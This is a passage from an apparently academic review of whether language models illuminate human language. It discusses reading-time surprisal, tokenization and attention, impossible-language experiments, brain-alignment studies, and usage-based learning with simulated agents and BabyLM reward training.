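Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose instead that reading times mostly reflect how common a word is and which one or two words came just before it. They compared three families of models at many stages of training, using eye movements from 470 people reading short passages and 14 reading a novel. The more closely a model's surprisal followed two-word statistics, the better it matched the time readers first spent on a word, with a correlation of at least 0.967 for every family and both sets of readers. A correlation across models does not prove that readers use two-word statistics, but it is plausible that they do, because readers usually leave a word within a quarter of a second, probably before they have fully combined it with the rest of the sentence. Michaelov and Levy do not claim that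 people rely only on such statistics, and they cite evidence that stronger models are better at predicting the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

Larger models do not always predict brain measurements better, however. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) found that predictions of brain scans get worse as model size increases, as they do for reading times.

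The earlier layers of a large model may also predict reading times better than its final output does. Models process each token in a series of layers, and the prediction normally comes from the last one. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) also took predictions from the earlier layers of 21 models. At their best layers, the larger models matched human data at least as well as the smaller ones did. For one set of stories, surprisal from the second fifth of the layers improved predictions of reading times more than three times as much as surprisal from the last fifth. On a slower task with the same stories, in which people chose which of two words came next, the last fifth did best.

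Some of this advantage may come from selecting the best-fitting layer, since the models had between 6 and 64 layers and more layers give more chances of a good fit. Selection is a less convincing explanation of why early layers match quick responses and late layers match slow ones. That pattern has exceptions, though. In one set of N400 recordings, for example, the earliest layers fitted best under the simpler of the study's two methods. In later work, *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) cites a finding that early layers better match ordinary reading, while later ones better match the difficulty of complicated sentences. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) reports that how far through the layers a model's prediction settles on a word also helps to predict how long people spend reading it.

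### Size as evidence about understanding

These studies measure how closely a model's expectations match a reader's, which is a poor guide to understanding. A reader who knows that Elvis was born in Tupelo will not slow down at *Tupelo*, but she understands the sentence at least as well as a reader who slows down. The fully trained models that best fitted reading times in the 2022 study had about 125 million parameters. Most models that small are no better than chance at working out what *let alone* implies, while some larger models that fit reading times less well can do it. If a close fit to reading times were a sign of understanding, the smaller models should do better than the larger ones at this task.

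Parameter counts help answer narrower questions, such as whether a model could have stored all its answers or whether a larger version might avoid a failure. A small model may misinterpret a construction because of its size rather than because it was trained on prediction. The number of synapses in a brain is no reason to discount a large model's correct interpretation.

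## How the design of language models differs from human language processing

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation. A transformer receives text as tokens, compares the tokens in a passage with one another, and learns by sending corrections back through the whole network. Human language processing differs in all three respects.

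### Tokens in place of words

GPT-2 receives *bookshelf* as "books", "he" and "lf", as Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues show in *Mission* (2024). An English speaker would divide it into *book* and *shelf*. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues point out that when *hyperactive* is split into "h", "yper" and "active", the last piece is a different token from the separate word *active*, so a model starts out with no information that the two are related. It has to learn the connection from the contexts in which the two tokens occur, whereas a person who knows *active* can make a good guess at *hyperactive* on first hearing it.

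Tokens also affect which rules a model learns easily. Kallini and colleagues made two altered versions of English, placing a marker for singular or plural four tokens after the verb in one and four words after it in the other. GPT-2 learned to count tokens better than words. People probably have nothing like tokens to count. But this fault is in a replaceable part of the design, since developers can also build models that read single characters.

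### Attention and memory

Attention is the part of a transformer that lets the representation of one token draw on others. For each token the network computes a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. It compares the query of the current token with the key of every token it can see, which gives each of those tokens a score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all visible tokens

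The current token receives the values of the others in proportion to these weights. Suppose a model must predict the verb after *The keys to the cabinet*. If *keys* scores 3, *cabinet* scores 1 and the other three words score 0, *keys* gets 78% of the weight and *cabinet* 11%. The model then passes on mostly information about a plural noun, which favours *are*. The smaller version of BERT makes such comparisons 144 times for each token, with 12 sets of attention parameters in each of 12 layers.

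The attention formula does not make distant tokens harder to retrieve than near ones. GPT-2 can use up to 1,024 tokens of context, and many newer models can use hundreds of thousands. People usually remember the gist of a sentence but soon forget its wording. They also struggle with *The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit ran away*, which is grammatical but makes them hold three nouns in mind while they wait for the verbs.

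In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) describe attention as, in effect, perfect memory over long sequences of words. They suggest weakening it, because a model with a poorer memory might rely more on relations between nearby words and so fit human language better. Exact memory does not prevent a model from understanding a text, and a person who had it would presumably understand more, but it makes some tests harder to interpret. In the passages about Terry and John, for example, RoBERTa could have found the right adjective by copying it from an earlier sentence.

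BERT and RoBERTa fill a gap using the words on both sides of it, whereas a listener has to start interpreting a sentence before the speaker has finished it.

### Backpropagation and text

The training software adjusts a model's parameters by backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from the prediction error to calculate an exact correction for each parameter. In the brain, a synapse seems to change mainly according to the activity of the cells it connects and the chemical signals around it. Neuroscientists have not found a mechanism that would adjust a synapse according to its exact share of a distant error, though some think the brain approximates backpropagation by other means.

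Networks trained this way also tend to lose old knowledge when they train only on new material, whereas a child can spend a summer speaking Spanish without forgetting English. Developers avoid the problem by mixing old and new material in the training text.

Prediction, the goal of a language model's training, is more plausible as part of human language processing than the mechanism by which the model learns. In *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*, Ambridge and Blything (2024) say that constant prediction by listeners is "as close as you'll get to an established fact" in the psychology of language. A brain and a network could both learn from failed predictions but adjust in different ways.

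Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, also compare the energy use of brains and language models. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while the company xAI reportedly needed 70 megawatts to run 100,000 chips in Memphis, equivalent to the power used by 3.5 million brains. We can learn little about language from this comparison, because a data centre of that size can serve millions of people and the figure depends on the hardware as well as the model.

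Most models learn from text, whereas children first learn from speech or signing. Writing can mark distinctions that a listener has to hear. Chinese words that differ only in tone, for example, are written with different characters. Developers choose to train models on text, however, and other neural networks learn from sound. Ambridge and Blything cite work by Gašper Beguš on such networks, which develop internal states corresponding to the sound features linguists describe.

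### Is a transformer a blank slate?

If a learner with nothing built in can acquire grammar from text, children may not need an innate grammar either. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues claim that a transformer is such a learner. They call it a blank slate because its design is not based on language or the human mind and its parameters start as random numbers. They report Tal Linzen and Marco Baroni's objection that a network has an internal architecture, and that changing it changes which linguistic patterns the network learns. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues reply that every physical learning system has some architecture, so by this standard nothing could be a blank slate.

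That answer largely concedes the objection. An untrained model has random parameters and so has no knowledge of English, but it can still favour some patterns over others. The models in Ahuja and colleagues' experiment favoured a rule based on sentence structure, while those in Yedetore and colleagues' favoured one based on word order. Both sets of models started with random parameters, so the randomness cannot explain either preference.

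The transformer's history also makes the chapter's claim doubtful. Its inventors wanted a better translation system, and developers have since kept the changes that improved prediction. Ambridge and Blything stress that engineers made hundreds of decisions about architecture and learning, and that different decisions would have made the models match human judgments more or less closely. A design can come to suit language through such choices even if nobody builds any grammar into it.

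The chapter could make the narrower claim that the transformer starts without built-in nouns, verbs or sentence structures. This is enough for its argument against innate grammar, because that argument concerns knowledge specific to language. The narrower claim leaves open which biases the transformer has and whether children share them.

### Impossible languages

Researchers have looked for these preferences using "impossible languages", whose rules break patterns that linguists think all human languages follow. Moro defines them as languages in which a word's position in a sequence rigidly determines its relations to other words. For example, such a language might make any sentence negative by adding *no* after the third word. In a 2023 newspaper essay, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility".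 They cited a 2020 study in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers found that an older type of network easily learned subject–verb agreement even in partly reversed sentences.

Kallini and colleagues tested the claim on a transformer. They made twelve altered versions of the BabyLM training text and trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch five times on each. For comparison, they also trained the model on ordinary English and two lightly marked versions of it. The table shows how some of the alterations change *He cleans his very messy bookshelf*, with the full stop as a separate token.

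| Alteration | Result | Difficulty for GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, different every time | *messy books his he very . lf He cleans* | highest |
| One fixed order for each sentence length | *cleans He messy books he lf very . his* | high |
| Fixed order within groups of three tokens | *his He cleans books very messy . he lf* | close to English |
| Reversal after a randomly placed marker R | *He cleans his very messy books R . lf he* | close to its control |
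| Singular marker S four words after the verb | *He clean his very messy bookshelf S .* | very close to its control |

The measure of difficulty was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 2 equals the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. On 10,000 test sentences, the unaltered or lightly marked versions had the lowest perplexity in every group, though the differences were very small for the counting rules.

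GPT-2 showed the same preference among the counting rules, predicting the marker best when it came directly after the verb, as an English ending does. Kallini and colleagues then swapped internal states between sentences with singular and plural subjects to find where the model stored the subject's number. For both the natural and the unnatural rules, the model carried the number forward to the place just before the marker, but it learned the natural rule sooner. The researchers concluded that the model is biased towards relations between nearby words, which human languages also favour.

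Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reply that the difficult languages were difficult for uninteresting reasons, such as randomly ordered words having no structure to learn. A simple calculation supports this point. Nine different tokens can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and if all are equally likely, no learner can predict which order will appear. This alone can raise the lowest possible perplexity about fourfold, so GPT-2's poor result on random order is no evidence of a bias.

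Fixed orders are a better test. If a reader could undo the reordering, the sentence still contains the same information, and an ideal learner would eventually predict it as well as ordinary English. GPT-2's trouble with these languages therefore reveals a preference. But Bowers and Mitchell point out that a separate order for every sentence length amounts to many languages in one, which almost any learner would find harder. They emphasise that GPT-2 learned some impossible languages nearly as easily as English, which they consider enough to show that it is not an adequate model of human learning.

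Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the experiment with nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. They trained GPT-2 on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia in each language and on six altered, "impossible" versions of it. The real language was easier for GPT-2 in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. GPT-2 did better on the real language in eight of the nine cases when the alteration swapped neighbouring tokens, but in only two when it reversed whole sentences. Differences between real languages were also larger than the effects of the alterations. Russian, for example, was harder than any impossible version of English.

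Counting only the direction of each difference gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one, and most of the learning curves in this study almost coincided. The study also used a different tokenization method and training schedule from Kallini and colleagues. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that such choices could reverse the results, but argue that a good measure of learnability should not be so sensitive to them, which is a fair criticism of both experiments.

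Later work has not settled the matter. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2 ended with a loss of 0.83 on English and 1.81 on reversed English. The study trained only one model per language, and a gap that large is hard to reconcile with the small differences for reversed text in the other two experiments. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) describes another study in which models learned altered languages more slowly but eventually predicted them about as well as the originals. Model size may also matter. In *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), Jia, Zhang and colleagues argue that large models master the kinds of language that Kallini and colleagues designed.

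Whether humans can learn rules that ignore sentence structure is less certain than the debate suggests. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) recounts a 1993 study of Christopher, a man with an exceptional talent for languages, who tried to learn an invented language called Epun. Neither he nor a comparison group could learn the rules that ignored sentence structure. But Futrell and Mahowald point out that in a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. Bolhuis and colleagues cite another finding from the same experiment, that a brain network including Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to the impossible rules.

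If people can learn some impossible rules at a normal pace, a model's ability to do the same does not show that it differs from them. The volunteers were adults, and children might fail to learn the same rules, but raising a child on an impossible language would be unethical. Chomsky's claim of "equal facility" is too strong for GPT-2, which learns some impossible languages less easily than English. So far, though, its preferences seem to reflect a general bias toward simple patterns and short distances, and they do not match the limits that generative linguists propose.

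Kallini and Potts propose using such mismatches to improve the models. They would change the architecture until it separates possible from impossible languages more reliably, then ask which change made the difference. They also mention an objection by Tim Hunter, who designed new pairs of languages to test whether models are sensitive to constituents, the groups of words that make up a sentence. Such a test would address the dispute more directly than shuffling tokens, since generative linguists hold that the rules of human language apply to these groups.

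### Similarities inside models and brains

A model might work differently from a person and still arrive at similar internal representations. Construction grammarians expect knowledge of constructions to be graded, with some sentences better examples of a pattern than others. *He gave her a muffin* is a more typical ditransitive than *He baked her a muffin*. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Supantho Rakshit and Adele Goldberg that found this kind of gradience in Pythia's internal representations. The finding fits the theory better than all-or-nothing categories would. But one would expect graded states from a network that learns by many small adjustments, so the finding is weaker evidence that Pythia works as a speaker does.

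Guo and colleagues, who also ran the experiments on verbs like *donate*, compared models with brains directly. They used scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* for about 100 minutes, 49 of them in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French. For each of seven models, they fitted a formula that predicted brain activity from the model's internal states during eight parts of the recording, then tested it on the ninth. Scans are noisy, so they divided the correlation between predicted and actual activity by a ceiling based on how well listeners' brains matched one another:

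alignment = correlation with the model's prediction / ceiling

For LLaMA-2 and the English listeners this was 0.213 / 0.251, or 0.85.

| Model | Main training language | English | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | English | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2 7B | Chinese | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R | many languages | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2 have the same architecture and size, but their alignment with Chinese listeners differs greatly because Baichuan2 was trained on much more Chinese. A high alignment score is therefore poor evidence that the transformer's design resembles the brain's. It may show only that the model and the listener have learned the same features of a language. Guo and colleagues take this explanation seriously, and they say that their method compares representations and cannot show whether brains and models perform the same computations.

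Tokenisation also affected the comparison. XLM-R split the average Chinese word into 2.4 tokens and the average English word into 1.4, and the layers that best matched Chinese listeners were later than those that best matched English listeners. The extra tokens could explain up to about 60% of that shift, which might otherwise have looked like a difference between the brains of Chinese and English listeners.

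Grammatical differences between languages seemed to matter more in a frontal region associated with syntax than in a temporal region associated with word meaning. Construction grammar predicts this, but so do other theories that separate syntax from meaning. With only three languages, each trend rests on three data points. A different laboratory scanned each group, and the people heard the story, whereas the models received it as text. A raw correlation of 0.213 leaves most of the measured activity unexplained, and much of that is noise.

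### Models as theories of speakers

A model could be a good theory of what speakers know even if its parts do not correspond to parts of the brain. Ambridge and Blything make the boldest case for this. They asked text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, to rate sentences such as *Someone laughed the man* and *Someone made the man laugh* on a five-point scale, and compared its ratings with those of adults. For each verb they calculated a preference:

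preference = rating of *Someone laughed the man* − rating of *Someone made the man laugh*

The model's preferences correlated with people's at 0.92 overall, and at 0.90 and 0.84 for the two sentence types separately. In a smaller test with three invented verbs for ways of laughing, falling and disappearing, a related model favoured the *made* pattern, as an English speaker would, with a score of about 75 out of 100.

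Ambridge and Blything argue that no theory stated in words can make such precise predictions without extra assumptions. To predict how bad *Someone laughed the man* sounds, a supporter of preemption has to count the uses of *laugh* in competing patterns. The theory does not settle whether *She laughed him out of town* or *She laughed a hearty laugh* counts as a use of *laugh* with an object, whereas a language model produces a rating without anyone having to decide. When critics ask where the theory is, Ambridge and Blything answer that "the model is the theory". Every assumption is written out in computer code, and they see no reason why a successful theory must be simple enough to understand intuitively.

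The linguist Stefan Müller (2025), in *Large Language Models*, replies that they confuse the code with the trained network. Programmers know what the code does, but they cannot tell from it why the network rates one verb above another, because that depends on the training text. He asks readers to imagine a perfect replica of a human brain, which would give the same ratings as the students in the experiment. Building it would be a triumph of engineering, but the replica would not be a theory of language, because a theory contains general laws about its subject that researchers can test and reject.

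Ambridge and Blything anticipated a similar objection, that English speakers also give reliable ratings but are not considered theories. They answer that people built the models, and that the engineers' choices amount to a theory of how language is learned. This is a reasonable description of the code, but the same code learns Finnish or Chinese from different text, so the code alone cannot explain what is special about *laugh*.

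Müller's argument about explanation is the stronger one. A correlation of 0.92 shows that text contains enough information to predict the ratings, and any theory of verbs should now be able to match it. But the correlation does not show how the model arrives at its predictions. For example, models' preferences closely match people's, but the experiments by Wang and colleagues mostly found evidence against preemption as the cause. The experiment on *laugh* also illustrates a practical problem with treating a commercial model as a theory. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-002 before Ambridge and Blything could test the invented verbs on it.

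Müller accepts models as experimental subjects, provided that linguists then test the resulting ideas on people. He also thinks the models' success makes innate grammar less plausible, though he believes other evidence had already refuted Chomsky's proposals.

### Marr's three levels

In their original article, Futrell and Mahowald claim that language models can serve as "model systems" for language, much as mice do in medicine, which is a more modest claim than Ambridge and Blything's. *Are Language Models Models?* (Resnik, 2026) tests this claim against three levels of explanation distinguished by the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level describes what problem a system solves and why, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level describes its physical machinery. For example, a pocket calculator and a child with a pencil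 may solve the same sum using different steps and different machinery.

Resnik thinks models clearly fail at the level of implementation, because the researchers who developed neural networks gave up biological detail to get better performance. Futrell and Mahowald do not claim otherwise.

The dispute is mostly about whether language models and people use similar algorithms. Supporters argue that a hard problem has few good solutions, so two systems that solve it are likely to work alike. Resnik replies that sharks and dolphins both hunt prey in the sea, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. He also imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written and become brilliant conversationalists within a year. Scientists could examine the aliens' brains freely, but would have no reason to expect to find human mechanisms. Medical researchers study influenza in ferrets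 because they already know that ferrets' lungs resemble ours, but linguists have no such knowledge about transformers.

The example of the aliens is a good argument against inferring from fluency alone that a model uses human mechanisms. It is a weaker argument against research that looks inside the model and then checks for the same pattern in people, although the brain scans show how easily training text can produce a resemblance between the two.

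At the computational level, Resnik objects to the search for one elegant principle behind all of language. Evolution adapts old parts to new purposes, so human language probably depends on several specialised systems, and a theory built around prediction would still have to explain how they work together in real time. The objection, which Resnik also applies to Chomsky's theories, does not rule out prediction as part of the explanation.

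He is happy to use language models as tools. A psychologist can take a word's probability from GPT-2 and use it in a theory of reading that also includes the limits of human memory. The theory needs a reasonable estimate of how much readers expect the word, and it doesn't matter that GPT-2 calculated it with attention.

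## Interaction, shared situations and speakers' intentions

Babies hear their first words from people who are handing them things, taking things away or trying to get their attention. Usage-based linguists think that words and sentence patterns get their functions from such exchanges, so a system trained only on text would lack part of what they mean by knowing a language. Training a model on only as many words as a child hears, or giving it a more brain-like design, would not answer this objection.

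### Reading intentions and finding patterns

The developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello attributes children's language learning to two sets of skills, intention reading and pattern finding. Intention reading is working out what another person is trying to communicate. It depends on gestures such as pointing and on joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and know they are doing so. Pattern finding is noticing what different experiences have in common, including which words tend to occur together. Training a language model to predict text rewards something much like pattern finding.

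Beuls and Van Eecke (2024), in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?*, use three exchanges to illustrate how the skills work together:

1. A toddler hears *bear gone* just as her teddy bear disappears from sight. She doesn't know either word, but she guesses that the whole phrase is about the bear's disappearance.
2. She later hears *ball gone* as a ball disappears. By comparing the two events, she can infer that *bear* and *ball* refer to the toys and that *X gone* reports that something has disappeared.
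3. An adult wants the bear and says *gimme bear*. The child already knows *bear*, so she only has to work out the rest, and she guesses that *gimme X* is a request.

The child could learn from the three phrases alone that *gone* follows a noun and *gimme* comes before one, but not that people use the first pattern to report something and the second to ask for something. The child learns that from what the speakers are doing, which is why usage-based linguists say that a construction's function comes from its use.

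A child's guess can also be partly wrong. Beuls and Van Eecke describe a Flemish toddler, aged two years and two months, who heard adults say *goed weekend* ("have a good weekend") when they left his day-care centre. At home he began to say it whenever he left the room to fetch a toy. He had learned that people said the phrase when taking leave of each other, but not that it was about the weekend. On the usage-based account, children correct such mistakes through further use, because constructions that help them communicate become stronger and the others weaken or change their function.

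An animal can understand what someone means by pointing only if it expects that person to be helpful. Goldberg cites experiments in which chimpanzees did not understand a person who pointed to hidden food, although they did understand one who reached for it as if to take it. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) notes that human speakers also communicate through touch, distance, laughter and timing, most of which are missing from a written transcript.

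As children grow, their language depends less on their surroundings, and they can talk about absent or abstract things. Beuls and Van Eecke maintain that even words such as *democracy* and *eternity* rest on experiences, such as those of authority or boredom. This claim is harder to demonstrate than the one about *bear gone*, since adults learn many words and phrases by reading. The usage-based account is most convincing about a child's first words and patterns, on which later learning can build.

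### What text leaves out

Bunzeck, Zarrieß, Hartmann and Lieven base their objection to language models on this account of learning. They accept that children, like models, track frequencies, but they think some statistical patterns in language may be side effects of what people do with it. If so, a language model learns these patterns without taking part in the activity that produced them. Its success would then support usage-based linguists' claims about finding patterns, but not their claims about how forms get their functions. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues are more confident that models are evidence for usage-based theories of learning.

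The commentary's best evidence is a 2019 study of verb endings by Felix Engelmann and colleagues, who compared a computational model with children learning Finnish and Polish. The children and the model learned the endings in a similar order, with one exception. Adults talking to children use the form for *you* very often, and the model produced it well before the form for *I*. The children produced the form for *I* earlier and more accurately. They presumably wanted to talk about themselves, which a learner could not discover by counting endings. This is a single exception, but it is the kind one would expect if communication affects what children learn.

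Jennifer Culbertson, Simon Kirby and Kenny Smith, who study the evolution of language, provide evidence that communication also shapes languages themselves and is needed to keep them useful. In their laboratory experiments, one person learns a miniature language and reproduces it, and the next person learns from that version. If nobody uses the language to communicate, it becomes easy to learn but useless for communication.

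This finding doesn't show that every learner must communicate to acquire the patterns that communication created. Culbertson and colleagues themselves suggest that language models produce human-like language because people with real communicative goals wrote the training text. A model that has never made a request could therefore learn a pattern that exists because people needed to make requests, but it might still be unable to tell when someone is making one.

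Bunzeck and colleagues also criticize how researchers test models. Some tests use minimal pairs, and others compare a model's surprisal for words with the ages at which children learn them. Both resemble laboratory experiments on people more than ordinary conversation, and tests of social knowledge turn social situations into written problems. The criticism is reasonable, but it would be very hard to refute if no written test could count as evidence against it. A more promising way to test it is to build learners that interact and see what changes.

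### Words learned by pointing

Beuls and Van Eecke describe two experiments of this kind with simulated agents. The agents, which are not language models, store constructions explicitly, each with a form, a meaning and a score for how well established it is.

The first experiment, by Botoko Ekila and colleagues, begins with ten agents that have no words. They refer to objects in computer-generated images, each of which shows three to ten geometric shapes. An agent perceives each object as 20 numbers, such as its area, colour values, number of corners and position. An exchange proceeds as follows:

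1. The software selects an image and two agents, and reveals to the speaker which object it should refer to.
2. The speaker produces the word that best separates this object from the others. If it has no suitable word, it invents one, such as *demoxu*.
3. The listener points to the object that fits the word best, or signals that it does not know the word.
4. The speaker signals success or failure and points to the intended object.
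5. After a success, both agents raise the word's score, lower the scores of competing words and shift the word's meaning towards the object. After a failure, they lower the score, and a listener that did not know the word adds it.

The meaning of a word consists of a typical value, a spread and a weight for each sensor. To find out how well an object fits, an agent calculates:

fit = sum over sensors of [share of total weight × e^(−|reading − typical value| / spread)]

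Suppose a word depends equally on area and width. An object with exactly the typical width but an area one spread too large gets a fit of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.37, or about 0.68. An object two spreads from typical on both measures gets 0.14, so the listener points to the first. The weights let the agents discover which properties matter for each word.

Random pointing would succeed between 10% and 33% of the time, depending on the number of objects. The agents succeeded about 90% of the time after 50,000 exchanges, and 99.65% of the time on new images after a million. By then each agent used about 47 words, and in 94% of exchanges the listener would have chosen the same word as the speaker. The method also worked on chemical measurements of wine, where one agent's word *zapose* came to mean a sugar content typical of medium-dry wines.

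These agents can pick out the thing a word refers to, which Bender and Koller's octopus could not do. But the meanings they learn may not match human ones. One agent used *demoxu* mostly for small spheres, although the word's meaning involved only area, including the area of the rectangle around the object. The agents also have much less to work out than a child. Every utterance serves to identify one object, so a listener never has to determine whether the speaker is making a request, giving a warning or telling a joke.

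### Grammar learned from questions

In the second experiment, which Nevens and colleagues published in 2022, one tutor asks one learner English questions about the same kind of image. The learner knows no English but already has concepts for colours, sizes and materials. It can also perform basic operations such as separating an image into objects, selecting those of one type and counting them.

In Beuls and Van Eecke's example, the first question is *How many blocks are there?* The learner cannot answer, so the tutor supplies the answer, 4. The learner now has the image, the question and the answer, and searches for a sequence of operations that would produce 4. It might find this one:

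separate the objects → keep the cubes → count them

The learner stores this sequence as the meaning of the whole question. Later it hears *How many spheres are there?*, learns that the answer is 3 and finds a sequence that differs only in keeping the balls. By comparing the two questions and the two sequences, it forms a more general construction:

*How many Xs are there?* = separate the objects → keep the Xs → count them

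The learner also acquires *block* and *sphere* as separate words and records that both can fill the slot. It thus builds grammatical categories from the slots that words can fill, without starting from a category of nouns.

The learner may misinterpret a question and still answer it correctly. If the first image contained four cubes and four red objects, the learner might have interpreted *How many blocks are there?* as a question about red things. That interpretation would fail on an image with four cubes and two red objects, and the construction's score would fall. Constructions that work in many situations gradually replace the others. The learner accumulated many constructions at first and later discarded many of them. Its success rate reached 100% after about 25,000 exchanges.

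The experiment shows that a learner can acquire sentence patterns together with their meanings from situations and feedback, without anyone labelling the questions with their meanings. But the learner started with the operations and concepts it needed to build those meanings, and it always received a correct answer. A child who hears *bear gone* gets no such answer, and has to consider whether the adult is reporting, playing or offering comfort. "Intention reading" is a generous name for the agent's search, because the experimenters had already decided that the tutor was asking a question about the image.

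The language was also artificial. *The Computational Learning of Construction Grammars* (2024) surveyed models of this kind and found none that learned an individual's grammar from real observed exchanges without help. Each relied on utterances already divided into words, supplied meanings, or preset words or categories. The models that didn't need annotated meanings, including the one by Nevens and colleagues, all learned from artificial utterances.

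Beuls and Van Eecke argue that such agents avoid the kind of hallucination language models produce, meaning fluent statements with no basis in fact, because whatever an agent says is tied to a situation and a purpose. That is true, but the agents can talk only about the objects in front of them, and it is an open question whether they would remain as reliable with the vocabulary of even a three-year-old. Beuls and Van Eecke do not claim that the agents will soon match language models.

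### A toddler's camera

Other researchers keep the neural network and give it more of a child's experience. Beuls and Van Eecke cite a 2024 experiment by Wai Keen Vong and colleagues, who trained a model on what one toddler saw and heard. A head-mounted camera had recorded 61 hours over 19 months. If the child was awake for 12 hours a day, the recordings cover less than 1% of the child's waking hours in that period.

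Such recordings contain some of what text leaves out. A camera on a child's head shows roughly what the child is facing, so it often captures words together with the object that the child and adult are attending to. But a model that learns from the recording takes no part in this joint attention. It cannot reach for the object, look puzzled or ask for its name, and no one changes what they say because of how the model responds.

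Beuls and Van Eecke think researchers could in principle collect much richer data with sensors modelled on human senses, though the technical, ethical and financial obstacles are considerable. They concede that their argument against language models would no longer hold if models had human-like sensory input and a human-like communicative goal. They consider the second requirement much harder to meet.

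### Rewarding small models for communicating

Some researchers in the BabyLM challenge have tried to give small models such a goal. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a 135-million-parameter model on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. Zarrieß and one other writer of the later commentary worked on this study, so they had tested the effect of interaction themselves. The team divided the transcripts into groups of three turns. In one group, a child says *all gone*, the mother asks *where's the kitty?* and the child says *all gone* again.

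The researchers then tried two kinds of further training. In the first, they trained the model to prefer the child's real reply to a caregiver over a random reply of the same length. In the second, the model produced its own replies and the researchers rewarded the better ones. They tried four rewards, all relying on another language model. Three measured the reply's similarity in wording to a larger model's reply, its similarity in meaning to that reply, and the probability the larger model assigned to it. For the fourth, a model rated each reply from 0 to 5.

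The table shows how often each version ranked a real reply above a random one of the same length, and its accuracy on BLiMP, the collection of grammatical minimal pairs. Guessing would give 50% on both.

| Model | Real reply preferred | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BabyLM model, for comparison | 58.1% | 72.2% |
| Trained on conversations | 64.3% | 56.1% |
| Further trained on real and random replies | 68.4% | 55.6% |
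| Further trained with one of four rewards | 60.6–63.7% | 55.1–56.4% |

Training on conversations made the model better at recognising a suitable reply but left it much worse at grammar than the ordinary model. Further training to compare real and random replies helped with conversation, while all four rewards made the model slightly worse at it. The further training changed the BLiMP score by less than one percentage point, although Bunzeck and colleagues say in their commentary that training models to communicate usually lowers their scores on tests of language. The model's grammar was already weak before the further training.

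The rewards were poor substitutes for a conversation partner. No one needed anything from the model, and its success depended on a larger model's judgment of what a child should say. The rating instructions even penalized very short answers, although small children typically give short answers.

In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), Stöpler and colleagues trained a model in a setting closer to real communication. The model summarised a passage, and a second model answered a question using only the summary. The first model earned a reward if the answer was right, so it had to pass on information that the second model lacked. Padovani and colleagues report that this changed how the first model wrote but did not improve its scores on linguistic tests. They describe a similar result from Nikolaus and Fourtassi, who rewarded utterances that a parent would be unlikely to question.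 Their model produced fewer ungrammatical utterances, but its scores on grammar tests hardly improved.

These results are only weak evidence against the usage-based account, which says that interaction teaches children what forms are for, because tests of grammatical form are a poor measure of that. A better test would check whether interaction helps a model distinguish a request from a report, or notice that a listener has misunderstood. The results do show that adding a reward to a small language model is not enough to reproduce what a child gets from a parent.

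Futrell and Mahowald regard the lack of interaction as a limitation of current research that future work can overcome. They warn against an "As Good As It Gets Assumption", which treats models' present shortcomings as limits in principle. Bunzeck and colleagues leave open whether current designs can be reconciled with realistic language use, so the two sides are closer on this point than the tone of their exchange suggests.

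### Goldberg's six parallels

Goldberg once had similar doubts about models trained only on text, because the functions of constructions are essential to communication. She still thinks no human could learn a language just by listening to the radio, even for a billion years. But ChatGPT convinced her that a machine could do something similar. She drew six parallels between speakers and recent models.

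| Parallel | Speakers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect memory and generalisation | keep partial memories and extend familiar cases to similar ones | compress their training text and fill gaps between familiar cases |
| Conformity | tend to follow their community's conventions | learn to predict conventional text |
| A network of constructions | learn it from language, other people's intentions and the world | learn it from huge amounts of text |
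| Interpretation in context | use words and surroundings | use the preceding text |
| Links between distant words | rely on working memory and attention | rely on the transformer's attention |
| Helpfulness | tend to be helpful to others | receive extra training to be helpful |

Two of the rows contain differences that Bunzeck and colleagues emphasise, since models learn their network of constructions without reading intentions and interpret language without the surroundings in which it is used. The row on context is partly out of date, because many current models also process images and sound. The parallel about conformity may also hide a difference in why people and models conform. Goldberg cites experiments in which children and chimpanzees learned a series of steps for obtaining a reward. When an easier way became obvious, the chimpanzees stopped following the steps, but the children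 continued because that was how it was done. A language model conforms because its training penalises departures from the text.

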